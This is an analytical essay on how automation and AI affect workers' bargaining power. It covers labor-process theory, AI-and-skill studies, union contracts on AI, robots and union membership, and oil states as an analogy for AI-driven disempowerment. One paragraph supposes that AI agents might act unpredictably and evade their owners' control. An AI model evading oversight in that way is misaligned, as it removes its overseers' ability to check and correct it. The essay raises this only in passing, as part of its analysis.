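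These interviews show that managers cared about control, but not that control determined their choice of machine, since the Air Force's money and technical demands favored the same one. Noble's evidence on how firms used the machines is stronger. At a Connecticut plant where much of the programming was simple, he asked two managers why the operators didn't do it themselves. They said operators could not set cutting speeds or understand the code. Noble pointed out that operators already did both, and the managers then admitted that they didn't want operators to do the programming.

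The machines were less reliable than their buyers had expected. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone who understood metal had to stand by and correct the cut. Firms that had put unskilled people on the machines soon reversed that decision because crashes were expensive. Operators also used the speed dial to run jobs at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by setting the program to 130 percent. Others locked the dial, but then nobody could make the adjustments that good parts required. The machinists kept their power because the machines were unreliable, and would have lost it to a system that could correct its own cuts.

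Noble also compared a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, that was similar in size and used the same types of machine. In Lynn, only programmers and supervisors could edit the programs. In Kongsberg, operators routinely rewrote them, and a programmer there said the operator knew best. The Norwegian union had hired government computer scientists in 1971 to study the new technology for it, and it had a "data shop steward" who examined each system before the factory introduced it. This suggests that workers with enough associational power can regain control of planning. But the two plants also had different owners and operated under different laws, and Noble considered Kongsberg unusual even for Norway.

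In letters to the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows questioned how far the American story applies outside the aircraft industry. Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking firm in Michigan, wrote that aerospace companies owned fewer than 10 percent of the machines. Small workshops owned most of the rest, and the same person there often did both the programming and the cutting, which made the job more skilled. Fallows admired Noble's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

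### Games, rules and freedom within limits

Braverman wrote a lot about managers but little about how workers responded to them. In 1974 the sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in South Chicago and found that another sociologist, Donald Roy, had studied the same shop thirty years earlier. Roy had seen workers restrict their output and laugh when a superintendent demanded 25 or 30 pieces by eleven o'clock. Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) asks instead why the workers worked as hard as they did.

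Burawoy argued that the work had become a game. Operators earned a bonus if they beat the quota for a job, which they called "making out". They competed to make out, but never reported more than 140 percent of the quota, in case management raised the quota. They got angry with the people who brought their materials late much more often than with the company. Managers often tolerated the tricks that operators used to win. Burawoy argued that workers who play such a game come to accept its rules, including the rule that the company keeps the profit.

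To check whether workers brought these attitudes from home, Burawoy compared the output of 185 workmates by age, race, education, marital status, experience and seniority. The differences were small, which suggested that the organization of the job mattered more. Heron (1982), in *The Anatomy of Work*, finds this unconvincing because age made a clear difference and there were too few women to compare with the men. Heron also objects that people don't choose factory work the way they choose to play baseball, because they need the wage, and that Burawoy never showed that the game, rather than this need, kept them from opposing the company.

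The economist Andrew Friedman explained the variety of workplaces by distinguishing two kinds of control. Under direct control, which Taylor had practiced, managers supervise closely and leave workers little discretion. Under "responsible autonomy", managers give workers some freedom and hope they will use it for the firm's benefit. Friedman thought workers' resistance had pushed managers toward responsible autonomy.

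Richard Edwards divided control into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. In small firms the boss does all this in person, which Edwards called simple control. Technical control builds the pace of work into the machinery, as on an assembly line. Bureaucratic control relies on written rules, job grades and the prospect of promotion. Edwards presented the three types as successive stages, but Heron points out that textile mills had technical control well before 1900 and railroads had bureaucratic control in the 1850s. Edwards's main example of bureaucratic control was Kodak, which had no union, and he paid little attention to the unions that forced other employers to adopt written rules in the 1930s and 1940s. Promotion rules can tie workers to a firm and also protect them from a foreman's favoritism.

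### Whether skill fell

By the 1980s most sociologists thought technology was increasing the share of skilled jobs. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticized Braverman's thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, with particular attention to computerized office work. *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation* (1988) used official statistics and a survey to study the highly automated US communications industry. It found that jobs became more skilled between 1950 and 1980, but that deskilling then began as the industry moved toward open competition.

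The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a firm replaces 100 machinists with 70 less skilled operators and 10 programmers, and other firms hire 20 more engineers. The machinists' old job now takes less skill, but the average skill across the 100 new jobs could be higher than before. A historian studying the machinists would report deskilling, while an economist using census data might report that skill had risen.

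Braverman disputed the census data on the grounds that fast-growing industries recruit people from farms, and the statistics count the move into a factory as a step up. He considered farming a craft that takes most of a childhood to learn, so he saw the move as a loss. He also thought that people's idea of what counts as skill had declined along with the jobs. This is a fair warning about official job categories, but it makes the deskilling thesis hard to test, because a critic can never be sure of using the right standard. Marx's work does not settle the question either. Adler, in *Marx machines and skill*, reports that earlier scholars had found two accounts in it, one that relies partly on deskilling and another that is more complex.

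In 1990 the British scholar Paul Thompson tried to rescue the theory by separating it from deskilling. His "core theory", as Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, summarize it, makes four claims:

1. Surplus value comes from the labor process, so the workplace deserves special attention.
2. Competition forces employers to keep changing how people work.
3. Employers need some system of control, because buying people's time does not guarantee their effort.
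4. Workers and employers have opposed interests, but employers also need cooperation, so workers may resist, adapt or consent.

None of this implies that skill must fall. An employer might deskill one group, train another and leave a third alone, depending on what is most profitable. The revision fits the evidence much better than Braverman's original thesis, but it predicts less because almost any change in skill is compatible with it.

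### Algorithms as managers

Software can now direct, evaluate and discipline workers at once. Ride-hailing and delivery companies, for example, use it to assign tasks, set their pace and rate workers, a practice called algorithmic management. Qin and Cheon reviewed 313 papers on computing and labor and found many older methods of control in digital form. Platforms award badges and rankings that turn long hours into a game, much like making out. Workers also resist in familiar ways. Some London bus drivers left the performance monitors on their buses switched off, and others drove just well enough to keep expectations low. The review covers what researchers have studied, mostly particular cases, so it cannot show how common any of this is. It also cites Holm and Lorenz, who found that AI reduced workers' autonomy at every skill level when it gave them orders.

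AI can also collect workers' knowledge, Taylor's first principle, without an observer timing them with a stopwatch. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) traces this back to the origins of computing. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of logarithms into simple steps for human clerks, and Babbage then designed a machine to perform the steps. In the early 1960s the Italian Marxist Romano Alquati studied the Olivetti computer factory and argued that workers' constant small decisions were a kind of information that gave the product its value. Companies can now record many such decisions and train a model on them.

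*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. The tool had learned partly from the best agents' conversations. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and experienced agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. During software outages, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than they had before its introduction, which suggests they had learned from it.

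In this case AI raised the skill of novices and narrowed the gap between them and experts. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. If the experienced agents went on strike, the company could therefore train replacements in a third of the time. The agents as a group probably lost marketplace power even though the novices gained skill, so skill is an unreliable measure of that power.

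Other studies suggest that people learn less, or forget more, when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and randomly assigned half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the developers with AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Those who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish clinics performed without AI, some before the clinics introduced an AI detection system and some after. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The system used image recognition, not generative AI, and the study was not randomized, so other changes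 at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

The results are compatible, since a tool can improve people's work while they use it and weaken their ability to work without it. Which effect matters more for their bargaining power depends on who owns the tool and whether they can take it to another job.

### When there is nobody left to manage

Burawoy's 185 workmates, the support agents and the Polish doctors all had jobs. A researcher working in a factory can see a machinist slow down a machine, but not the people the factory no longer hires. The jobs under study may not last either. Burawoy said in an interview with Varela (2019), also titled *Manufacturing Consent*, that the kind of workplace he had described more or less disappeared in the 1980s, much sooner than he expected.

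Employers need a system of control only while they have workers. In 1957 the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy described production as a loop of information that passes through people and machines, and that closes when a device replaces the last person. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* quotes this passage but argues that labor remains central to automated production. It relies on Marx's idea of the "collective worker", which includes everyone whose work contributes to a product, engineers among them, as well as the knowledge built into the machines. This describes present-day AI well, since it still needs engineers, electricians and people to label data. Under full automation, though, the collective worker would consist only of past labor, which nobody can withdraw.

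Cohen argues in *A Labour Process to Nowhere* that the whole debate after Braverman gave too much attention to control and too little to exploitation. If employers control workers only to profit from them, they have no reason to keep controlling or employing them once they can profit without them. Labor-process theory can help explain why employers tired of managing people would pursue full automation, but it explains much less about what happens to those people afterward.

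AI agents could give owners a new problem of control. Braverman assumed that the buyer of a machine knows what it will do, but AI agents are less predictable than a lathe. An owner may ask for one result and get another, and may need to plan the agents' tasks and check their work, much as Taylor's planning office did with workers. The people who did this checking would have some workplace power for as long as owners could not automate it. If the agents evaded control altogether, owners would lose power without workers gaining any.

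In the same interview with Varela, Burawoy said that stable wage work had become so scarce that being exploited was now a privilege, and that this made workers quieter. He was unsure whether to call this consent or just compliance. Managers who no longer needed workers' effort would have no reason to seek their consent or compliance.

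## Records of strikes and bargaining under automation

Workers and employers find out how much they need each other when work stops. Strikes and contracts therefore give more direct evidence of worker power than pay or skill does. The record is incomplete, though, because a union that expects to lose may never strike.

### How machines change a strike

Deskilling and a larger reserve army weaken workers' marketplace power, while a machine that can take over during a stoppage weakens their workplace power, even if it otherwise stands idle. Suppose a strike costs a factory $1 million a week. The owner can afford to lose $4 million, which is four weeks of striking, and the union can support its members for eight weeks, so the owner has to give in first. If standby machines can do three-quarters of the work, the strike costs $250,000 a week and the owner can hold out for sixteen weeks, so the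 union runs out of money first.

Employers can try to replace workers with a machine that does the job badly. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, dismissed its helpline staff after they tried to form a union, and managers then tried to replace the helpline with a chatbot. The charity soon took the chatbot offline because it was giving people with eating disorders advice on losing weight.

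Associational power tends to decline more slowly. A union with fewer members collects less in dues, and workers who lose their jobs often move to workplaces that are smaller or harder to organize. Members may also disagree more, since technicians who maintain the machines can gain from automation that eliminates their colleagues' jobs.

Automation can also give the remaining workers more bargaining power. If ten crane operators replace 200 people who carried cargo by hand, the ten can stop the same ship by striking. They have fewer colleagues to persuade and fewer families to support during a strike, and a large raise for ten people costs the employer little. Their power lasts until the employer finds a way to run the cranes without them or send the cargo somewhere else.

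### The spinners and the self-acting mule

Marx and Ure both described the self-acting mule as a weapon against strikes. *Richard Roberts*, Samuel Smiles's short life of the Manchester engineer who invented it, explains how employers came to order the machine. Spinners were the best-paid workers in a cotton mill, and everyone else there depended on them. They often struck when trade was good, because a stoppage then hurt most. During a long strike in 1824, several mill owners asked Roberts for a mule that would run by itself. He answered that he knew nothing about spinning, and they had to come back twice. After four months' study he built a machine that needed only a few boys and girls to watch it and mend broken threads, and he patented it in 1825. Smiles took the employers' side and called the strikers "refractory", but his sequence of events is plausible.

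In the cotton industry, men kept the job of minding the new machines, with younger assistants under them, and their union barred outsiders from the trade. *Growth, Profits and Technological Choice* (Procter and Toms, 2000) uses company accounts to work out who gained from this arrangement between 1880 and 1914. From 1896, cotton profits rose while profits in British industry as a whole declined. Yet cotton workers' real wages grew less than those in other industries.

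Procter and Toms blame the bargaining system. The Brooklands agreement, which ended a lockout in 1893, allowed wages to change only once a year and by no more than 5 percent. Both sides accepted that wages should follow the state of trade, but only the employers knew their exact profits, and they had good reason to understate them. Those profits were high enough that employers had little incentive to buy the newer ring-spinning machines. The spinners were strong enough to keep their jobs but did not win much of the industry's growing profits. Their lack of information seems to explain this at least as well as the spinning mule does.

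### What the dockworkers sold

Before shipping containers, gangs of dockworkers loaded cargo piece by piece. On the US West Coast, union rules limited the weight of each load and set the size of the gang. The union gave up many of these rules in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which let employers change working methods and bring in labor-saving machines. In return, dockworkers got job security, higher wages and better pensions. Employers paid about $29 million into a fund for the dockworkers over five and a half years.

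FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the industry's savings between 1960 and 1966 at about $200 million, roughly seven times the size of the fund. The union's leaders thought they could obstruct the machines for a while but would eventually face a showdown, with few allies and a hostile government. They therefore agreed to give up their power to obstruct in exchange for money while employers were still willing to pay. Laine and Mohseni similarly advise people to bargain early over AI.

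Air Freight News reports figures from a later comparison of the coasts by Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director. Between 1960 and 1970, container cargo through West Coast ports rose from 494,000 tons to 8.7 million. The number of registered dockworkers there fell by 10 percent, from 16,002 to 14,381. On the East and Gulf coasts it fell by 35 percent, from 27,998 to 18,197. The union on those coasts had strongly resisted automation. According to the historian Marc Levinson, it eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers, and a tax on containers was still paying some New York dockworkers in 2005.

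The comparison doesn't prove that accepting machines saves jobs, since the Vietnam War and growing trade with Asia brought the West Coast extra cargo. On both coasts, much of the loss fell on people who would otherwise have become dockworkers. Huetsch finds a similar pattern in a model of automation, where unions reduce older workers' losses by up to 4 percent of lifetime consumption but increase the losses of people who start work during the change by up to 2 percent.

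The West Coast agreement did not bring lasting peace either. Dockworkers there struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over who would pack the containers. They also objected that employers were hiring crane operators as permanent staff instead of taking them in turn from the union's hiring hall. The operators had the most workplace power, so separating them from the other dockworkers threatened the whole union.

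Dockworkers still have strong bargaining power. In 2023 the West Coast union won a 32 percent raise over six years. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, counted more than 16,850 registered workers in December 2022, 54 percent more than when the union accepted new technology in 2002. The association has an interest in showing that automation creates jobs, and much of the increase may reflect growing trade.

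But shippers can also route cargo around a choke point. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) expected the share of US imports from Asia that land at Los Angeles and Long Beach to fall from 56 percent in 2003 to 42 percent by 2030, partly because a wider Panama Canal lets ships sail directly to the East Coast. The association used this forecast to argue for automation, but the alternative routes also make a strike at those two ports less damaging to importers.

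Dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024 and won a raise of about 62 percent over six years. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side on automation before the dockworkers ratified the full contract in February 2025. The contract bans fully automated equipment but lets employers add partly automated machines if they guarantee accompanying jobs. The dockworkers used their workplace power, with some political help, to limit machines that could eliminate that power, but they will have to win the ban again when the contract expires in 2030.

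### Robots, wages and union membership

Dockworkers are in an unusually strong position to bargain, so their contracts are weak evidence about most workers. Statistical studies cover far more people but usually measure pay or union membership instead of workers' power.

The threat of automation may be enough to lower wages. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined US survey data with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation. The threat lowered wages in the occupations it affected, even without any automation. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, because unionized workers have more to lose. In the earlier bargaining example, a new AI that costs 50 a day lowers the wage by 25 without a union and by 37.50 with one. In a model by Leduc and Liu (2024), the threat holds wages down most in booms, when labor becomes scarce. The effect of the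 threat is hard to isolate in real data because jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad.

Robots seem to hurt some groups of workers badly. The Century Foundation found that one more robot per 1,000 workers in American Midwest manufacturing was associated with 4 to 5 percent lower wages for young workers with little education. *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment* (Lewandowski and Szymczak, 2024) examined 13 EU countries from 2006 to 2018 and found that robots increased the share of workers who were in part-time or temporary jobs but wanted something better. Robots accounted for about 1 to 2 percentage points of that share. The effect was smaller where more workers belonged to unions, but laws protecting employees from dismissal made no apparent difference.

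Two studies examine whether robots weaken unions. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, combined surveys with censuses to estimate union membership in the regions of 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. An extra 17 robots per 100,000 workers reduced the share of workers in unions by about 0.18 percentage points. That is about a third of a standard deviation of the variation left after removing lasting differences between regions and each country's yearly changes. Membership across these countries fell by about 6 percentage points over the whole period.

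Almost all of the effect on unionization came from people moving between industries. Robots reduced employment in car plants and other unionized factories, while employment grew in less unionized work such as logistics and personal care. Agnolin and colleagues found no clear effect within industries. They suggest that factories mostly cut jobs by hiring fewer people, and existing employees are more likely than new ones to belong to a union. A union can therefore lose members while still representing the same percentage of a workforce.

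Balcázar's *Unions and robots* (2022) covers US congressional districts between 2004 and 2014. One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 700 fewer union members in a district and a 0.07-point fall in the share of workers in unions. Balcázar found no effect on strikes, but workers gave less money to political campaigns, and members of Congress became 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to vote the way unions wanted.

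Balcázar offers a different explanation from Agnolin and colleagues, arguing that skilled workers have less reason to join unions when robots make them more productive, because unions tend to narrow the gap between skilled workers' pay and everyone else's. Consistent with this, the effects were larger in districts with more educated workforces. Neither study covers generative AI, which can replace some skilled workers too.

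### Contracts about AI

Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118. Under the writers' new contract, a studio cannot make a writer use AI, but a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Organized Workers Are Shaping AI Usage* therefore overstates the writers' victory a little when it reports that screenwriters, not studios, now decide whether and how to use AI. The contract also prevents studios from treating an AI draft as source material, which could have let them pay a writer only for a rewrite. It did not settle whether studios may train AI on old scripts. The actors won a rule requiring studios to get their consent before replacing them with digital replicas, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*.

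Other unions have since negotiated over AI without long strikes. By July 2026, the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, had between 85 and 90 contracts with AI clauses. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, the contract requires that AI support workers, not replace them, and that managers negotiate before introducing new tools. The hotel and restaurant union UNITE HERE has won advance notice and severance pay. One of its leaders told Nonprofit Quarterly that "we're never going to save every job".

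A clause requiring notice of automation gives a union time to organize but doesn't make the AI more expensive. A severance clause does, but only once for each job. The Associated Press has agreed to use generative AI in producing news only with the "direct involvement and oversight" of employees. This preserves journalists' ability to stop news production, but it sets no minimum number of journalists, so a small staff could oversee a much larger output.

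Most workers have no such protection. Axios reports that unions represented 16.5 million US workers in 2025, the most in 16 years but only 11.2 percent of the total. Coverage is lowest in some of the office jobs where AI is most useful, at 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance, compared with about 36 percent in education and libraries. Some programmers are now organizing, but they have already lost part of the marketplace power that would have helped them.

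There is little evidence yet on whether employers obey the clauses. At Politico, managers introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission. The union forced the company into arbitration, and the company dismantled the tools. The journalists won an important precedent, but the tools made mistakes, so the company lost little by giving them up. A harder test would be a tool that worked well enough to replace half the newsroom.

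AI has also divided unions. Truthout (2026) reports that National Nurses United supports a bill to pause data center construction, while the electricians' union opposes any ban because its members build data centers. For now AI complements electricians' work, and the construction boom gives them more marketplace power. The American Federation of Teachers has accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a training center. Its president says the center will put teachers in control of AI in schools, but some members complain that the union never held an informed debate.

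### Law or technology

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the unions, thinks much of this worry about technology is misplaced. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that American workers lost power because politicians let employers fight unions, let inflation reduce the value of the minimum wage, and tolerated high unemployment, and that blaming technology excuses those politicians.

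They offer several kinds of evidence:

- Productivity grew quickly in the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading, yet unemployment fell and most workers' wages rose.
- Jobs have shifted between occupations more slowly as computers have spread. About 13 percent of employment changed occupation in the 1970s, compared with about 6 percent in the 2000s.
- Since 2000, the share of Americans with a high school education but no degree who have jobs has fallen sharply. In Germany and Britain, which use much the same technology, it has risen.

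Bivens and Zipperer also describe the electronic recorders that trucking companies use to make sure they pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. The same devices could prove how long drivers wait unpaid at ports, and Bivens and Zipperer think the strong truckers' union of the 1950s would have rejected the way companies use them.

The comparison with Germany is especially persuasive because German factories use more robots per worker than American ones. The productivity figures are less persuasive, because a standby machine adds nothing to productivity while workers are on the job but can still determine the outcome of a strike. The two causes also affect each other. If Balcázar is right, robots helped to weaken unions' influence over the laws that Bivens and Zipperer blame.

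An OECD working paper, *Automation and occupational wage trends*, suggests how both explanations could be partly right. If US union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, wages in routine jobs might have kept pace with those in low-paid jobs until 2015 instead of falling behind. But raising pay through union coverage may increasingly reduce the number of routine jobs.

Better evidence would come from comparisons that hold one cause steady while the other varies.

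| Comparison | If law and employer power matter most | If technology matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with similar AI but different labor laws | Workers lose power mainly where the laws are weak | Workers lose power everywhere |
| Jobs under the same laws, some of which AI can do | Workers in all the jobs fare similarly | Workers fare worse in the jobs AI can do |
| Jobs AI can do, when unemployment is low | Wages recover | Wages stay down |
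| Jobs AI can do, after workers form a union | Pay rises and the jobs remain | Pay barely rises, or the jobs disappear |

Elise Gould and Joe Fast of the Economic Policy Institute (2026) tried a version of the second comparison. Young college graduates are much more likely than other young people to work in jobs exposed to AI, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. Gould and Fast conclude that AI is probably not the cause. But the groups differ in many other ways, and they also cite payroll data in which entry-level workers in exposed occupations lost more jobs than their older colleagues. Unemployment is also a late sign of lost power, since a worker can accept lower pay to keep a job.

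At a May 2026 webinar with Bivens and Zipperer, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) described its level of alarm about AI as "pretty low" but still recommended stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment. The discussion also covered what to do if AI did make labor much less valuable, and the answer was that "ownership has to be redistributed".

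## States that did not need their people's work

Only a government could redistribute ownership on the scale that full automation might require. Writers on AI disempowerment doubt that governments would want to do this once they no longer needed people's work. Their main evidence is the rentier state, which is funded by resource income instead of taxes on its people's work. Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues, argue that oil lets rulers ignore their people and that AI could do the same for governments everywhere.

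Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with oil income can grow without taxing its citizens, and has money to bribe or coerce its critics. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing a slogan of the American Revolution.

### Oil and democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for other differences, such as income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. In countries like Nigeria and Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45 percent of the economy, oil lowered the score by an estimated 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. Starting to export $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score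 of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income had been $800, and by 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's effect on democracy. Countries that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Exports of food and other farm products, which take more workers to produce and bring governments less money, did not make countries less democratic. Another possible reason, closer to worker power, came from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who had argued that industrial and service jobs give people specialized skills and so more bargaining power against elites. Countries with more industrial workers were more democratic, but there was only weak evidence that oil kept people out of such jobs. The results therefore support the part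 of the argument about taxes better than the part about work.

Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and no study can account for all of them. A stricter method compares each country only with itself as its oil income changes. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect when he used this method. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied it in 2011 to data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil held back democracy. They also examined the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and concluded that these resources might have harmed democracy in only eight.

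In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that the effect depended on the period. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that most oil countries became more democratic over time, but had not checked whether countries without oil did so faster.

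Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies, known as the Seven Sisters, kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. The price of oil also rose sharply in that decade, so nationalization may be only part of the explanation. Oil fields had never needed many workers, but apparently this did not help dictators much until their governments controlled the income.

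Most later reviews find that oil has some effect on democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy on average, though the relationship varied by region and national institutions. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concluded that oil helps dictatorships survive, but the evidence on whether it weakens existing democracies is mixed. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become democratic since 1960.

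Others doubt that oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner think any such effect is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that even there the statistics may mislead, because they include the small monarchies that survived but not those that disappeared. Elsewhere, oil may have helped some new democracies last.

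The best evidence that taxes make people watch their government comes from an experiment Ross describes, with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers monitored officials more when they had to pay a tax, but not when the money came as a windfall. On a larger scale, the link is less certain. The political scientist John Waterbury found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had often caused revolts but had not led to demands for democracy.

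### Norway and the Gulf

Norway was among the 16 countries most dependent on oil in 1995, and it is one of the world's most democratic countries. When companies discovered its first big oil field in 1969, all Norwegian men and women had been able to vote for over fifty years. They had strong unions and courts, and could insist that the government save much of the oil money. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large income that doesn't come from taxing wages. However, its government still taxes wages heavily and most adults still work, so Norway never became a state that could do without its people's work.

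The Gulf monarchies come closer to not needing their citizens' work, but they don't neglect their citizens. *Position*, the paper on token taxes, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for free schools, free hospitals and many government jobs. Citizens there do lack a say in how they are governed. Their situation resembles the early stage of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people live well but have little influence.

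Gulf rulers need workers, but most of those workers are foreigners. In Qatar, almost nine out of ten residents come from abroad, and they do nearly all the work in private companies. Under the traditional sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay depended on the employer, and the United Arab Emirates has deported strikers. The economy would stop without these migrants, yet the state gives them far less than it gives citizens, whose work the economy needs less. Workers evidently gain little power from being needed if employers can replace them one at a time and the police can send them home.

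Citizens may do better partly because rulers fear them. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and benefits. This supports Mohseni's point that people get bargaining power from the damage they could do as well as from their work. But in Bahrain, which has less oil, the government crushed mass protests that year with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces.

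### Taxpayers, soldiers and schoolchildren

If rulers serve people because they need them, rulers should have given more when they began to need people more. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that this happened in Europe. Rulers needed money and men for war, and taking them by force was expensive and provoked rebellion, so they bargained, granting parliaments, legal rights and later public services in exchange. Tilly had earlier noted that foreign powers armed and trained the armies of many new states in the twentieth century, so those armies grew strong without having to bargain with civilians.

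In the nineteenth century, railroads made it possible to move and supply armies of millions, and governments began to conscript ordinary men. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". In 1918 the British parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men from the age of 19 if they had served in the First World War. It also took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years.

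The same law shows that the war effort's need for people's work was not enough to win them the vote. Women had to be over 30 and meet a property test, so most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories could not vote until 1928. Governments had always depended on women's work. Military service did not always bring an equal vote either. Prussia had conscripted men since 1814, but until 1918 its elections gave much more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax.

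Rights have also outlasted the need that helped to create them. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. It ended the draft in 1973 and kept the voting age at 18. Most western European countries have since ended conscription too, and none took the vote away from former conscripts. This is some of the best evidence against the AI disempowerment argument, although all these governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

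Governments usually provided schools before they allowed free elections. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2021) studied 109 countries over 200 years and found that state-run primary schooling began, on average, almost a century before democracy. In three quarters of the countries, most children could already go to school by the time democracy arrived. Pressure from voters therefore can't have been the main reason governments built the schools.

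Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan's work as evidence that states educate people because they depend on them. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where dictatorships needed educated workers and gave way to democracy about two generations later. But in the 2022 article they cite, Paglayan argues that governments in much of Europe and Latin America expanded schooling after civil wars and revolts to teach children to obey, as Chile's did after the civil war of 1859. Those rulers were responding more to the harm people could do to them than to the value of people's work. A government that could prevent revolts with AI surveillance would have less reason to build schools, and one that still wanted to teach obedience might be able to do it with AI for less money.

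### Governments that need investors

Marxists also explain a government's actions by whom it depends on, but they say it depends on the owners of capital. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Friedrich Engels called the modern state a committee for managing the common affairs of the whole capitalist class. This claim became harder to defend once workers could vote and their parties could win elections. Some later Marxists pointed out that ministers and business leaders tended to come from the same families and schools.

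In 1977 the sociologist Fred Block argued that politicians learn to avoid frightening investors. Governments need a growing economy to collect taxes and win elections, and growth depends on private investment. If a government frightens investors, they invest less or move their money abroad, and people lose their jobs. This explanation doesn't require capitalists to control the government. They don't need to agree with one another or form a union either, because each investor can act alone. Block thought governments had more freedom in wars and depressions, when they could direct the economy themselves or had little investment left to lose.

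France under President François Mitterrand is a common example. Mitterrand, a Socialist, took office in 1981, nationalized banks and large companies, and raised the minimum wage. Investors moved money out of the country, the government devalued the franc three times, and by 1983 it had turned to austerity. A large trade deficit and a promise to keep the franc's value close to the German mark's also put pressure on the government. In 1988 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a model to show that governments could have more room to act than Block's argument suggests. In the model, a tax on the profits that owners consume, but not on those they reinvest, need not reduce investment, unless owners expect the tax and invest less before it takes effect.

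Block and the AI writers both assume that rulers look after whoever can deprive them of something they need, whatever the rulers may personally want. Block focuses on governments' need for investors, and the AI writers focus on their need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Most governments today need all of these people, and the two arguments lead to different conclusions only when AI replaces some of them.

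If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, then by Block's argument the government would serve them more faithfully than before, since they could build their next data centers elsewhere. If the government owned the AI instead, it would be more like an oil state after nationalization, and would need neither workers nor investors. The history of oil suggests that government ownership would be better for dictators. It might be better for citizens too, but only if they already controlled the government.

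### What oil states still need

Even the richest oil states depend on some people, and full automation could end most of this dependence.

| What rulers need | In an oil state | In a fully automated state |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Foreigners who buy the oil | Perhaps no buyers, if machines make everything the rulers want |
| Work | Oil workers, migrants, doctors and officials | None |
| Force | Soldiers and police, who may refuse orders | Weapons that may need no soldiers |

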